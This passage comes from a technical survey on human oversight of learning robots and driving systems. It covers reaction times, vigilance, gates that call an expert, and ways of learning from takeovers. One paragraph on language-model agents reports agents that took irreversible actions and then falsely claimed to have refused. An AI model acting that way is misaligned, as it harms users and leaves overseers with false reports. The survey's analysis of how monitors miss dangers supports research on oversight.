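
$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 39 metres. A driver who takes 1.14 seconds to react stops after about 68 metres, and one who takes 2.72 seconds stops after about 107. Liang and colleagues warn against planning for the average, because a substantial minority of drivers take much longer. A driver who takes six seconds to react would travel 189 metres before stopping.

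Warnings can also come too late to be useful. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted the driver only about half a second before leaving their lane.

A learner in training often gives no warning, so the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided. Researchers who study drivers call this a silent failure. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier experiments in *From Awareness to Intent*. In one, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly when the lane-keeping system failed silently, and they strayed out of their lane more often. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than they did when driving manually. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* measured reaction times from the first visible sign of trouble and found averages between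 0.4 and 2.1 seconds. These figures are rough because each group had only six people.

Better displays may help supervisors. Wang and colleagues tested 48 drivers in a simulator and found that marking the objects the car had detected improved the drivers' awareness of the situation the most. Someone supervising a learner could notice that a pedestrian had no marker and take over before the car did anything wrong.

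### Attention over a long watch

Supervisors also have to stay alert between interventions. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes vigilance as keeping attention focused for long periods that require few responses, and notes that it often declines against a person's will. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes a classic experiment by Mackworth in which people watched a simulated radar screen for rare signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reports declines within a session of about 12 minutes, in which people tracked a target in a driving task while responding to signals.

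*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. Twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged its changes of course, speed and other settings, which came 8 to 92 seconds apart. They responded more slowly after longer waits. In the fitted trend, responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest wait than after the shortest, in which time a car at motorway speed travels about 6 metres. Participants did not respond in about 10 per cent of trials. They blinked more often and for longer as the session went on, but their responses did not clearly slow.

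The autopilot study offers limited reassurance for anyone supervising a learner. The autopilot made a change every 35 seconds on average, and participants had a break halfway through, whereas the supervisor of the careful Pong learner would wait 22 hours between attempted catastrophes.

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, studied what happens when people seldom have to act. In two simulator studies, 45 drivers each made five 25-minute trips in a car that steered and braked for itself. In one study, the system handled everything until it failed without warning. In the other, it also reached announced limits and asked the driver to take over. Drivers who had experienced these limits watched more closely and intervened better. Many responses to the unannounced failure were still dangerously poor, even though a monitoring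 system warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel 69 metres.

As a learner improves, each new example of danger takes longer to collect, and the supervisor is less ready to respond to it. Practice takeovers might keep supervisors alert, but they would add hours of human work.

### Dangers that leave enough time

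A human supervisor can catch a danger if they have enough time to notice it, decide and act between its first visible sign and the last moment when a correction still works. A car drifting sideways at 0.3 metres per second with 1.5 metres to spare gives the driver five seconds, which is enough for most attentive drivers. A slow robot arm pushing a part in the wrong direction may allow longer. Designers can sometimes gain time by slowing the system down, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Atari games, but this is seldom possible in moving traffic.

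A car travelling at 25 metres per second needs 39 metres to brake, so nobody can stop it in time if a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. In one of Wang and colleagues' scenarios, a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle that is visible from about 70 metres away. A supervisor with an average reaction time of 1.14 seconds would need almost all of that distance to stop from that speed. They would have to slow down for the parked vehicle itself, before anyone appeared, which a supervisor who waits for the learner to make an obvious mistake will not do.

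When a danger is slow but hard to see, such as a treatment that leads to a medical dead-end, the supervisor's knowledge matters more than their speed. Other dangers are visible and slow enough to stop, but they come after hours in which nothing has gone wrong, and a supervisor who relies only on their own attention may not be watching.

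## Letting the system decide when to call the expert

If people cannot stay alert for hours, the system can keep watch and call them only when necessary. In an agent-gated design (roboticists say "robot-gated"), the system computes a score at every step and calls the expert when the score crosses a threshold. Between calls, the expert can do other work or supervise other robots. The designers choose what the score measures, the threshold, and when the learner gets control back. EGPO uses the expert's action probabilities, but designers usually can't, because a human expert would have to supply them at every step.

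Most of these gates come from imitation learning, but a reinforcement learner can use them too.

### Predicted disagreement with the expert

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, in which a small neural network predicts whether the learner's steering differs from the expert's by more than a fixed limit. Zhang and Cho set the limit at 0.05, on a steering scale from −1 to 1, so that about 20 per cent of the initial examples counted as unsafe. The expert drives when the network predicts a larger difference, and the learner regains control as soon as the predicted difference falls below the limit.

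The expert was a rule-based controller in a racing simulator. With this gate in place, even a learner trained only on recordings drove its test laps perfectly. The expert was in control 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic. But the measure of disagreement ignored braking, so a learner that steered correctly towards a stationary lorry and never braked would have counted as safe.

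### Novelty and the risk of failure

Disagreement matters less when a robot arm is moving through empty space than when it is about to grasp something. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore measure two other quantities. Novelty is the disagreement among several policies trained on different samples of the expert's data, much like the "doubt" in HG-DAgger. Risk is the estimated chance that the learner will fail to complete the task:

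$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}_{\text{goal}}(s,a),$$

where $\hat{Q}_{\text{goal}}$ estimates the discounted probability of reaching the goal. If a robot has wedged a ring against the side of a peg, for example, the state may be familiar but the risk is high.

This kind of risk measures failure to reach the goal, not harm, so a robot that reaches its goal by knocking someone aside scores as safe. The discount also makes distant success look risky. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a state 100 steps from certain success has a risk of 0.63.

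The designers set a budget for calls, such as 1 per cent of steps. The system sets each threshold so that 1 per cent of the learner's past states exceed it. The learner gets control back only when it proposes an action close to the expert's and its risk is below the median. This stricter condition for returning control prevents rapid switching, just as a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

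In a study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, which called for help 8 times, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger, which called 22 times. When people had no card game and decided for themselves when to intervene, the robots completed 5.1. This is good evidence that a gate can direct attention better than a person watching three robots at once. However, the budget controls how often the system calls, not how many dangerous states it misses. If 5 per cent of states are dangerous, two thresholds that each flag 1 per cent of all states can catch at most two-fifths of the dangerous ones.

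### States with no way back

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a reinforcement learner together with a classifier that detects irreversible states, such as those where an object has fallen off the table. When the estimated probability of recovery drops below 0.5, the system calls a person. The person resets the scene, and the learner starts again.

The person also labels the states visited since the last call, but doesn't have to check each one, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. The person only needs to find the first irreversible state, by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains that state, and so on. A recording of 100,000 steps needs about 17 labels.

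Two simulated manipulation tasks needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one every 25,000 steps. But the system calls for help only after the learner is stuck in an "irreversible" state, meaning one that a person can repair but the learner cannot. A person can pick up a dropped mug, but the call comes too late if the mug is broken. Xie and colleagues also warn that the classifier may fail to recognise such states if they first appear late in training, which would delay the call.

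### A gate that learns when an expert would step in

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives a driving example in which novelty is misleading. The car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert wanted to intervene, but the policies in the ensemble agreed, so a novelty gate would not have called the expert. Later in training, the same gate would have called the expert on a curve that the learner could handle.

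Their adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM) learns a score $Q_I(s,a)$ for how likely the expert is to intervene. In states where the expert has acted, training pushes the score of the expert's action $a_E$ towards −1. It pushes the score of the learner's action $a_L$ towards +1 if the two actions differ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_I(s,a_E)+1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\|a_L-a_E\|^2>\epsilon\}\,(Q_I(s,a_L)-1)^2\big].$$

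A second loss passes scores back from each state to the one before it, as Q-learning does with rewards, so the score can rise before the learner makes a mistake. Removing this loss cut the success rate in driving tests from 82 to 57 per cent.

The expert chooses when to intervene during the first two runs, which supply the initial data. After that, the system calls the expert whenever the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores for the learner's stored states. The expert keeps control until the difference between the two actions falls to $\epsilon$, the average difference on the expert's stored data.

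As the learner improves, its scores fall, and Cai and colleagues expect it to call the expert less often. But the threshold falls too, and about 5 per cent of the stored states always lie above it. The expert's work can therefore decrease only if takeovers get shorter or the learner visits fewer of its high-scoring states.

The main test used the MetaDrive simulator and allowed each method 2,000 steps of the expert's time. If the expert decided when to intervene, every step counted, because the expert had to watch throughout. If the system decided, only the steps under expert control counted.

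| Method | Who decides | Expert-controlled steps | Total steps | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | System | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| Novelty gate | System | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | System | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody (recordings only) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |

The expert completed 84 per cent. AIM collected about twice as many corrections as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is fairer because both methods used about 2,000 expert-controlled steps. It suggests that AIM collected more useful corrections. In a second task, finding a way through four rooms, AIM succeeded 63 per cent of the time with 400 expert-controlled steps, compared with 42 per cent for ThriftyDAgger with 2,000.

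The expert in these experiments was a trained policy that could respond immediately. A person called away from other work needs time to understand the scene, and Cai and colleagues did not test their gate with people. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the gate saves expert time than that the handover is safe.

### A second agent that makes the corrections

*UniIntervene* automates the correction as well as the call. It adds a second agent to Luo and colleagues' robot system that looks for a lack of progress. A model estimates from camera images how close the task is to completion, as a value $V$ between 0 and 1. The gate then scores the last eight steps:

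$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}),$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in value over one step. The score is positive when recent progress averages less than 0.005 per step, a pace at which the whole task would take 200 steps. Recent steps count for more, and the factor $1-V_t$ shrinks the score as the task nears completion.

A neural network predicts this score, and the second agent steps in when the prediction is zero or higher. For example, the score is positive if the value rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.31 over eight steps. Once it steps in, the agent searches a memory of past episodes for the most similar situation and takes as its goal a better state that the robot reached later in that episode. It steers towards this goal for eight steps, and then the gate checks again. A person can still take over if the robot is in danger.

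The researchers tested the system with a real robot arm on five tasks: picking up an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a computer memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The trained robots succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts, compared with 81 for Luo and colleagues' system alone. People controlled 14.6 per cent of the training steps instead of 34.3 per cent. Seven extra successes in 100 could easily be chance, but the fall in human control is large and was measured over three training runs.

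The paper addresses attempts that are "not unsafe yet fail to progress", which it describes as the main burden of human supervision. It acknowledges that people are still needed for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

### Choosing between the learner and its helpers

UniIntervene's gate and recovery policy stay fixed while the learner improves. *UniIntervene++* replaces them with a scheduler that keeps learning. It chooses among three controllers:

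- the learner
- a controller that steers the arm towards a reachable point on a successful demonstration
- a program that combines movements, grips and pauses, based on the estimated positions of objects

Each controller runs for a limited time before the scheduler chooses again, so returning control to the learner is one of the scheduler's ordinary choices. The scheduler uses a form of Q-learning. Its reward is the task reward minus penalties for using either helper and for long turns.

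A helper that works well early on could keep control indefinitely, and the scheduler would never detect that the learner had improved. The system therefore tests the learner from time to time by making it work without help. The learner passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next test, while straying or a safety stop shortens it. This kind of testing is reasonable for folding a towel, but near a catastrophe it would mean removing protection to find out whether the learner still needed it.

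The researchers compared four systems on five tasks with a real robot arm, with 300 test attempts for each system.

| System | Successful attempts | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% |
| UniIntervene | 84% | 19% |
| Luo and colleagues' system | 84% | 54% |
| Liu et al.'s system, using one demonstration | 74% | 14% |

In a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its own success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent. Across all five tasks, however, the helpers and the human together controlled 56 per cent of the training steps. Without the program that combines movements, the learner never succeeded in either of the two tasks tested. Some of the human work has therefore moved into writing that program, and the 0.8 per cent figure does not include that work.

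The figure also leaves out time spent watching. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and a person was in control for only about 24 seconds of it. The system automates help for a stuck robot, but the scheduler cannot call for a human takeover, so a person still has to watch for danger. According to *UniIntervene++*, most human takeovers happened early in training, when the learner could enter unsafe states.

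### Why almost every alarm is false

A gate that looks for danger faces another problem, which is that danger is rare. Suppose that one step in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the gate detects 99 per cent of dangerous steps and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe ones. A million steps contain 100 dangerous ones. The gate catches 99 of them and misses one, but it also raises 9,999 false alarms. The probability that a call is real is

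$$\frac{0.99\times0.0001}{0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1 per cent.

At ten steps a second, a million steps take about 28 hours, and the expert would be called every ten seconds on average. Alarms on neighbouring steps would often merge into one call, but the expert would still learn that most calls are false alarms. For half the calls to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

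Gates that perform well in tests can have the same problem. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) tested a gate that calls a person when a robot's estimated progress drops or stalls. At the gate's best settings, its balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that the gate flags and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. The researchers chose tasks with plenty of failures. If only one run in 1,000 failed and both shares were 96 per cent, 1,000 runs would produce about 41 calls, only one of them for a run that failed. The gate also responds to signs that a failure has already begun, which may be too late to prevent harm.

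A false alarm wastes the expert's attention, while a miss can let the harm happen. An occasional miss is acceptable if the worst outcome is a dropped peg and the expert is spared from watching, but not if a single miss could kill someone. As with the Blocker, a lower threshold would mean fewer misses but more false alarms, until the expert was watching almost all the time.

A gate that saves the human's attention also removes a safety check, because someone busy with a card game probably won't notice a danger that the gate misses, while someone who is watching might.

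### Confident mistakes in unfamiliar states

The calculation above assumes that the gate is equally reliable everywhere, but misses are likely to be concentrated in states unlike the training data. The policies in an ensemble learn from the same expert, so they can all make the same mistake. If none of them was trained on black ice, they may all treat it as a wet road and maintain speed.

In ThriftyDAgger, one error can make both safeguards fail. Hoque and colleagues say that the risk estimate can be trusted only near the states it was trained on, so they use novelty to catch the others. But if the ensemble agrees on the wrong action in an unfamiliar state, novelty is low, and the gate relies on a risk estimate with no relevant data behind it. Some theorists avoid this by having the learner ask for help whenever a state is too far from familiar ones, which allows proofs but requires a suitable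 measure of distance.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well gates work in unfamiliar conditions. Learners mastered a set of training tasks, then faced altered versions in which they could hand control to an expert for a penalty. They could not practise with the expert beforehand. Across 19 simulated environments, none of the 23 methods was consistently best, and they scored well below a gate trained with access to both the expert and the altered tasks. The scores combined reward with the penalty for using the expert, so they measure how efficiently the gates used help, not how many accidents the gates would prevent.

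### Language-model agents that ask first

Language-model agents can send emails, delete files and operate other software, so they also need to know when to ask before taking a step they cannot undo. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all 19 open-weight models it tested typically acted at the first opportunity, without gathering information. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

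In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to decide whether an agent should act, gather more information or hand the decision to a human. They tried every permitted action at 1,036 decision points in a simulated environment and scored the 3,115 outcomes by task completion, amount of interaction and irreversible errors. A controller that learned to rank the actions scored 0.03 higher than one that learned only to predict their scores. This result comes from stored decision points, so it doesn't show how much harm the controller would prevent in use.

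Trying every action, including irreversible ones, is acceptable only in a simulation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise recommends that developers train web agents on copies of websites and require human confirmation for risky actions on the live site. The copy protects against a first catastrophe during training, so the human is needed mainly after deployment.

The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* leaves the underlying agent unchanged, so the agent does not learn from the human's answer. Simple approval also leaves the agent unchanged. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a gate that holds back destructive actions until the agent cites evidence or the user confirms a second time. The gate reduced over-correction, in which an agent damages correct work after a false accusation, by about 72 per cent. Such a gate can prevent harm immediately, but the agent may propose the same action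 again later.

Other systems do learn from the expert's answer. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a system when to defer to an expert, and turns each expert answer into a training example. *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets a model consult experts during training, then tests it alone. The model scored an average of 5 points higher on competition mathematics than one that explored without experts. Both systems ask because they lack knowledge or reasoning skill, not because an action is dangerous, so they provide little evidence about preventing harm.

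Training an agent to ask also doesn't guarantee that it will ask in new situations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that small models learned to request confirmation before using certain tools, but they tied the habit to the tools' names and lost much of it when the tools were new. One of the paper's remedies is to state each tool's effects in its description, for example by marking it as destructive.

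## What the learner can learn from a takeover

The system records every takeover, and designers have to decide what the learner should learn from the recording. Suppose a learner is controlling a robot arm that carries a glass of water across a workbench to a tray. In steps 1 to 3, the learner lets the glass drift towards the edge of the bench. A person takes over for steps 4 to 6, steers the glass back, and then returns control to the learner. The learner sets the glass down at step 10 and earns a reward of 1. The system also stores the actions the learner proposed during steps 4 to 6, which would have kept the glass drifting towards the edge.

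Researchers have used such recordings as actions to copy or as ordinary experience. They have also used them to penalize the steps just before the takeover, to rank the expert's actions above the learner's, and to guide exploration. These rules differ most in how they treat steps 1 to 3. Some lower the value of drifting, others leave it unchanged, and a badly designed rule can raise it.

### Copying the correction

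The simplest rule trains the policy to imitate stored actions, with a weight $w_t$ on each:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_L(a_t|s_t).$$

HG-DAgger gives the expert's actions a weight of 1 and discards the learner's. Sirius also keeps the robot's own actions, and weights all the data by how much the human seems to trust the robot. For example, if the person's steps had a weight of 3 and the steps just before a takeover had a weight of 0, training would make the person's three actions more likely, and steps 1 to 3 would have no effect. A positive weight on steps 1 to 3 would train the learner to drift.

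The rule assumes that the expert's action is right for the state, but it can fail even when that is true. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small counterexample. A learner first chooses left or right. If it goes left, it reaches a state the expert considers bad, and the expert takes over and demonstrates the way out. If it goes right, the expert doesn't need to intervene. A learner trained only on the expert's actions can copy the way out perfectly and still go left every time, because its data contain nothing about the first choice. Similarly, a robot could become very good at rescuing glasses from the edge without learning to stay away from the edge.

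Clumsy corrections can also make the learner worse. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained a robot to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, a task the human operators found difficult. HG-DAgger learned quickly at first, but its success rate fell to 40 per cent as poor corrections accumulated in the data.

Copying the operator remains attractive where nobody can write a reward. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave a large pretrained robot model unchanged and train a small network to adjust its actions by learning the difference between the operator's action and the model's. They prove that if the network also receives the model's action as an input, this is equivalent to cloning the operator. Suppose the model proposes moving 5 millimetres right and the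 operator moves 2 millimetres left, a difference of −7 if right is positive. The network can get −5 from its input, but it still has to work out the other −2, the operator's entire action, from the camera images. Guo and colleagues therefore withhold the model's action from the network. With two hours of human data, success at a socket-insertion task rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent, ahead of HG-DAgger and of the reinforcement learning system HIL-SERL.

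### Treating the takeover as ordinary experience

HIL-SERL is the robot system by Luo and colleagues. Its value network minimises

$$\Big(Q(s,a) - \big[r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_L} Q(s',a')\big]\Big)^2,$$

and its policy shifts towards actions with high values. Neither update depends on who chose the action. Takeover steps have more influence only because the system keeps them in both of its data collections and samples the two equally. If the demonstration collection holds 3,000 steps and the robot's own experience 30,000, a takeover step comes up 11 times as often as one of the learner's.

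This rule works without a skilled expert because the outcome determines what each action is worth, but the reward must be correct. In HIL-SERL, an image classifier decides whether the robot has succeeded, and a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate before the robot starts training can still make many mistakes during training. Zhao, Jin and colleagues therefore retrain their classifier whenever the operator corrects it.

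In the glass example, success at step 10 raises the values of the person's actions. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, they approach 0.74, 0.77 and 0.81 if the learner can finish the task afterwards. The effect on step 3 is less certain, because its update uses the value of the action the learner would take at step 4. If the learner would still drift, step 3 should get no credit. But the data contain no outcome for drifting at step 4, and a network that has just learned a high value for the person's action may also overrate the learner's, which would give step 3 credit it should not get.

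Methods that train on recorded returns have this problem more directly. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success after a human rescue can raise the values of the mistakes that came before it. *HIL-SERL* warns against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because they inflate the value estimates and can destabilise training. It recommends specific corrections, with unassisted practice in between.

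With this approach, the robot reached a 100 per cent success rate on all twelve skills below. The baselines were policies cloned from the same amount of human data.

| Skill | Training time (hours) | Success of cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% |
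| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 | 41% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% |

When the researchers chained the shelf skills together, the robot assembled the whole shelf in 10 out of 10 attempts, compared with 1 out of 10 for cloning. The robot learned the Jenga skill from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, so that result is not evidence about takeovers. Correcting a whip live would have been impractical.

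HIL-SERL's success also depended on limiting what the robot had to explore. Zhao, Jin and colleagues moved objects by up to 30 centimetres, compared with less than 10 in earlier work, and left the arm free to rotate. In their tests, HIL-SERL never hung the knot by itself.

### Penalising what came just before

HIL-SERL makes no use of the fact that a person objected to what the robot was doing. *RLIF* (2023) does, by giving the learner a negative reward just before a takeover. With a penalty of 1, the rule is

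$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the expert takes over at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Step 3 gets the penalty. If the learner would keep drifting in the same states, value updates pass −0.95 back to step 2 and −0.90 to step 1. The learner receives no reward or penalty for the person's actions, so someone who recognises danger but handles the arm badly can still teach it what to avoid.

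The rule assumes that people take over at consistent moments. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds, or 33 steps for a robot that acts ten times a second. The rule may therefore penalise the same action in one run but not in the next.

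Their own method, GAINS, keeps the penalty of 1, adds a reward of 10 for success and predicts a range of possible returns for each action. It then samples several actions and picks the one with the highest average over the lower part of its range. Suppose one action returns 9 half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always returns 3.5. The first has the higher overall average, at 4. But if the system averages only the lowest 70 per cent of outcomes, the first scores 1.9 and the second still scores 3.5, so the robot takes the second.

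Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks, in which people decided when to intervene and trained policies made the corrections. In the box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94 per cent of the time, 44 percentage points more than RLIF, 67 more than HIL-SERL and 75 more than Sirius. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13 points and training included 28 more safety violations on average. A violation meant that the robot left the permitted workspace, moved too fast or collided with itself. These results are direct evidence that learning from the timing of takeovers can reduce unsafe behaviour, at least in simulation.

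A fixed penalty still treats a stalled arm and a falling glass alike. In ReF-HIL, people can mark states from which the robot cannot recover. If each step costs $c$, the value of such a state over the next $h$ steps is

$$F_h = -c\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k,$$

which is the return of a robot that never succeeds. Training passes this value back to the actions that led there. The idea resembles Fatemi and colleagues' treatment of medical dead-ends, but here the robot has to reach an unrecoverable state before anyone can mark it. That is acceptable for a jammed plug but not for an injury.

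### Ranking the expert's action above the learner's

Expert intervention learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues, also learns from the times when nobody intervened. It gives each action a cost $C(s,a)$ and chooses the action with the lowest. A takeover sets three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned} C(s,a_L) &\le B && \text{on steps the expert let pass,}\\ C(s,a_L) &> B && \text{on the last few steps before the takeover,}\\ C(s,a_E) &< C(s,a') && \text{for every other action } a' \text{ during it.}\end{aligned}$$

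$B$ is the boundary between acceptable and bad, and training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. If "the last few steps" means two, step 1 counts as acceptable and steps 2 and 3 count as bad. The person's actions in steps 4 to 6 must rate better than every alternative.

The method assumes that an expert who does not intervene approves of what the robot is doing, and that the expert steps in as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable region. Spencer and colleagues tested it on a tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp corner without hitting anything. The method needed 311 steps of human control, against 223 for HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger's steering was 60 per cent jerkier, because its data consisted mostly of sudden recoveries, but it kept slightly further from obstacles (44 centimetres on average, against 40). The extra information made the driving smoother, but there is no sign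 that it made it safer.

Inconsistent experts limit this method too. In a racing game, the expert was a trained network that often gave similar-looking scenes very different scores. With this expert, Expert intervention learning and HG-DAgger both learned quickly and then stopped improving.

HACO, the method of Li, Peng and Zhou, applies a similar ranking to driving. It uses no task reward and raises the value of the human's action relative to the learner's rejected one, much like EGPO's conservative value loss. Proxy value propagation, by Peng, Mo and colleagues, gives the two actions fixed targets:

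$$\big(Q(s,a_E)-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_L)+1\big)^2.$$

The values of the person's actions in steps 4 to 6 move towards +1, and those of the learner's rejected proposals move towards −1. Steps 1 to 3 have no label and take their values from the steps that follow. Once the learner has adopted the person's action at step 4, step 3 can get a value of about 0.95, so the learner values drifting towards the edge almost as highly as steering away from it.

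Predictive preference learning, a 2025 method by Cai and colleagues, extends the ranking to states that the learner never reaches. Before the robot acts, the system predicts where it would end up if it kept repeating the proposed action, and shows this path to the expert. If the path leads to a crash, the expert takes over. The system then assumes that the expert would prefer the same correction in each of the next $L$ predicted states $\tilde{s}$, and minimises

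$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_L(a_E|\tilde{s})-\beta\log\pi_L(a_L|\tilde{s})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. With $\beta$ = 1, the loss is 1.39 if the learner gives the expert's action a probability of 0.2 and the rejected action 0.6. It falls to 0.29 when the probabilities are reversed. A second loss trains the learner to copy the expert's actions in the states where the expert actually took over.

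In the glass example, the predicted states lie closer and closer to the edge and then past it, so the learner gets training data about the approach to an accident without having one. The method therefore suits high-risk states, as long as the expert's correction is still right for the predicted states. A gentle turn that is enough 30 centimetres from the edge may be far too little at 3 centimetres. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learner can fall short of the expert. The limit includes one term that grows when the preference data don't cover states the learner visits, and another that grows when the corrections applied to predicted states are wrong. A larger $L$ tends to reduce the first term and increase the second. In three test environments, the method reached high success rates in fewer steps than proxy value propagation.

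### Using the takeover as a hint about where to explore

*Q-OIL* treats a correction as a sign that the person's route is worth trying, even if the person followed it badly. The system adds a small bonus $b$ to the reward on every takeover step. A single value network would pass this bonus back to the steps before the takeover, rewarding the learner for provoking it. Suppose $b$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the learner's next action is always worth as much as the recorded one. Without the task reward, the person's action at step 4 is worth 0.30, and each drifting action in steps 1 to 3 is worth 0.29.

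Q-OIL prevents this with two value networks, or critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic adds the bonus but uses the task critic to value everything that follows:

$$\begin{aligned} Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),\\ Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + b + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').\end{aligned}$$

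On steps without a takeover, $b$ is zero. The policy follows the optimistic critic and is also weakly encouraged to copy the person's actions. Steps 4, 5 and 6 now get 0.1 each and steps 1 to 3 get nothing. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus over every square the learner had visited and the learner got stuck, while the learner with two critics reached the goal. On simulated robots, two critics worked with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, performance got worse as the bonus grew.

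The method assumes that corrections move the learner toward better actions and that their influence fades as takeovers become rarer. Some influence may remain, because if the learner stops using one of the person's actions, that action keeps its bonus in the stored data and can still look better than an alternative that is superior by less than $b$. Using a small bonus limits this error.

The study's four participants supervised six methods in 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions. HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn the two simulated tasks within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. On a real robot arm, one person supervised three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30 per cent less human effort.

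The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model on two tasks that need two arms. They compared it with reinforcement learning that also copied the corrections but gave no bonus.

| Task | Q-OIL, success | Without the bonus, success | Q-OIL, steps under human control | Without the bonus, steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% of 30 attempts | 0% of 30 | 18.1% | 25.2% |
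| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% of 10 attempts | 30% of 10 | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The backpack result is too large to be explained by luck in the test attempts, though another training run might have given a different result. In the pouring task, the difference between seven successes and three could easily be chance.

Applied to the glass of water, the rules treat the same six steps as follows.

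| Method | Learner's steps 1 to 3 | Learner's rejected proposals in steps 4 to 6 | Person's actions in steps 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignored | Ignored | Copied |
| Sirius | Copied according to their weight | Ignored | Copied with extra weight |
| HIL-SERL | May rise if later success leaks back | No direct effect | Raised by later success |
| RLIF | Lowered, most of all step 3 | No direct effect | No bonus or penalty |
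| Expert intervention learning | The last few marked bad | Ranked below the person's | Ranked above all others |
| Proxy value propagation | Take their value from what follows | Lowered | Raised |
| Predictive preference learning | Ignored | Less likely, in predicted states | More likely, there and in the states visited |
| Q-OIL | No bonus | No direct effect | Raised by the bonus |

### When the corrections are poor

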